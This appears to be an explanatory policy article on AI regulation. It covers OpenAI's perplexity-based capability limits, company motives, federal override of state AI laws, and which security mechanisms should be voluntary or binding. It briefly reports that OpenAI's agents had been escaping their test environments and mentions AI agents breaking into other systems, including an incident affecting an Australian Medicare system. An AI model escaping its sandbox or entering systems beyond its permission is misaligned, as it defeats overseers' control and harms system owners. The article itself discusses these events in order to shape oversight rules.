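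OpenAI would base the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. A perplexity of 8 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options, so lower is better. Pachocki concedes that companies' figures are hard to compare and that perplexity doesn't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. InfoCom adds that OpenAI's published figures come from its internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. That would make a perplexity limit hard to enforce.

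### What do the companies want?

Companies may ask for rules to improve safety, to have the same rules everywhere, or to burden their competitors. The evidence is consistent with a mix of these motives.

OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September. It says the pause put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it did not know whether other developers had comparable standards. A company in that position could sincerely want a common rule, like the firm in the earlier two-rival game that is willing to invest in security if the other does. But OpenAI had urgent reasons of its own to pause, because its agents had been getting out of their test environments.

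Uniformity also matters. OpenAI and Google had already asked for federal law to override differing state rules. OpenAI and Anthropic still supported the Illinois bill, according to the Daily Herald, even though it added an audit that neither California nor New York requires. They may have judged that a third law so similar to the others would add little burden and might become the national model.

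The companies probably don't support the state laws as protection from competitors, since the laws exempt companies with less than $500 million in revenue from most duties. Such protection is a more serious concern with release gates and capability limits. Requiring an expensive evaluation before each release would burden the largest companies least, and a limit set just above OpenAI's current level wouldn't restrict OpenAI until it reached that limit.

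Kate Brennan of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, doubts OpenAI's support for stronger standards because the company opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024 (Jolyen, *OpenAI Executive Proposes AI Policy Agenda Ahead of 2028 U.S. Election*). She also thinks Lehane's agenda does too little to stop technology companies from keeping most of the economic gains. OpenAI has since supported several state laws, so it may have changed its mind or may prefer the weaker bills that followed.

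Outsiders can judge a company's proposal by its terms, even if they can't determine what its leaders want. A proposed rule is more credible if it would bind the company proposing it, someone else would check compliance, and the penalty would be large enough for the company to notice. The September proposal does reasonably well on the first two criteria, while the December proposal doesn't yet specify who would enforce it.

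### Federal override of state law

IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* explains that President Trump's December 2025 order tries to limit state AI laws through Justice Department lawsuits and cuts to federal broadband funding. Canceling a state law takes an act of Congress or a court ruling, not just an executive order, and Congress had apparently not passed a general override by early December 2026. New York and Illinois enacted their laws after Trump signed the order.

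The state laws already allow for a federal standard. California can let a developer meet its incident reporting duties by following an equivalent federal rule, and New York can do the same if the developer sends the state a copy of each report. Illinois can accept federal compliance in place of its whole Act, but only if the federal rule also requires equivalent audits.

Congress could therefore give companies nearly uniform rules by passing a law at least as strict as the Illinois one. It would need to override state laws only if it wanted a weaker standard or wanted to stop states from adding requirements later. Companies can fairly complain about fifty different reporting forms, but that doesn't justify removing the states' rules without replacing them.

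### A test for each mechanism

When deciding whether a mechanism can stay voluntary, it helps to ask whether the company gains from cooperating, whether others can check that it does, and how bad one refusal would be.

The last question matters because high participation is enough for some purposes and not for others. Suppose six developers each have a 95% chance of cooperating, independently of one another. The chance that all six cooperate is 0.95⁶, or about 74%. That is enough for sharing lists of suspicious addresses, since one absence only makes the lists a little shorter. But if the developers are guarding weights that could help someone build a biological weapon, a 26% chance that at least one doesn't do it properly is far too high. Legal penalties and inspections should reduce that chance, though not to zero.

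| Mechanism | Does the company gain? | Can others check? | How bad is one refusal? | The test favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing ordinary threat data | Yes, it gets warnings back | Partly | Usually minor | Voluntary |
| Accepting government red teams and staff vetting | Yes | Yes, the agency knows | Moderate if the company is otherwise secure | Voluntary |
| Reporting flaws found in others' software | Usually | Partly, through published records | Usually minor | Voluntary |
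| Reporting weight theft and break-ins by AI agents | Rarely | Rarely | Severe | Binding |
| Securing the most capable models' weights | Only in part | Not without an audit | Severe and irreversible | Binding |
| Giving testers early access to the most capable models | A little | Not while participation is secret | Severe, especially for open weights | Binding |
| Keeping to shared capability limits | Not if rivals go ahead | Not yet | It could undo the agreement | Binding, once someone can measure them |

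The voluntary mechanisms still need government help, such as the 2015 Act's legal protection and money for maintainers. Flaw reporting can stay voluntary because several researchers often find the same flaw, so one company's silence doesn't keep defenders unaware of it for long.

A duty to report incidents should cover only a few serious events. If companies had to report every suspicious login, agencies would receive more reports than they could handle, and companies would hesitate to share informal warnings that might later count as admissions. Congress could start with the state laws' 72-hour deadline, drop the requirement that somebody be hurt, and require the developer to tell the owner of any system that its agents entered. In the Medicare case, this would have warned the Australian government at least a week earlier.

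For securing model weights, the European approach of a general duty with a flexible code looks better than a fixed list of defences. An auditor would also need to test the defences, not only compare them with the company's own framework. The duty should become stricter as a model's capabilities increase, because a small company with an ordinary model has little that a foreign state would want to steal.

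The case for requiring testing before release is less clear-cut. No developer is publicly known to have refused a test, so compulsory access might change little at first. It would matter if a developer did refuse, or wanted to publish the weights of a very capable model without first showing them to anyone. Congress could require access for a fixed period without giving testers a veto. Whether the government should also be able to block a release is a separate question. That power would need written reasons, short deadlines and judicial review, all of which were missing from the June suspension of Anthropic's models.

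Capability limits wouldn't work as a voluntary scheme, since any developer that broke the agreement could gain an advantage over the others. But they aren't ready to become law, because nobody outside the companies can yet measure when a model has crossed one. For now, Congress could require developers to report their results on a common set of independently run tests. The results would give legislators the measurements they need to set a limit, and would show whether perplexity is useful for that purpose.
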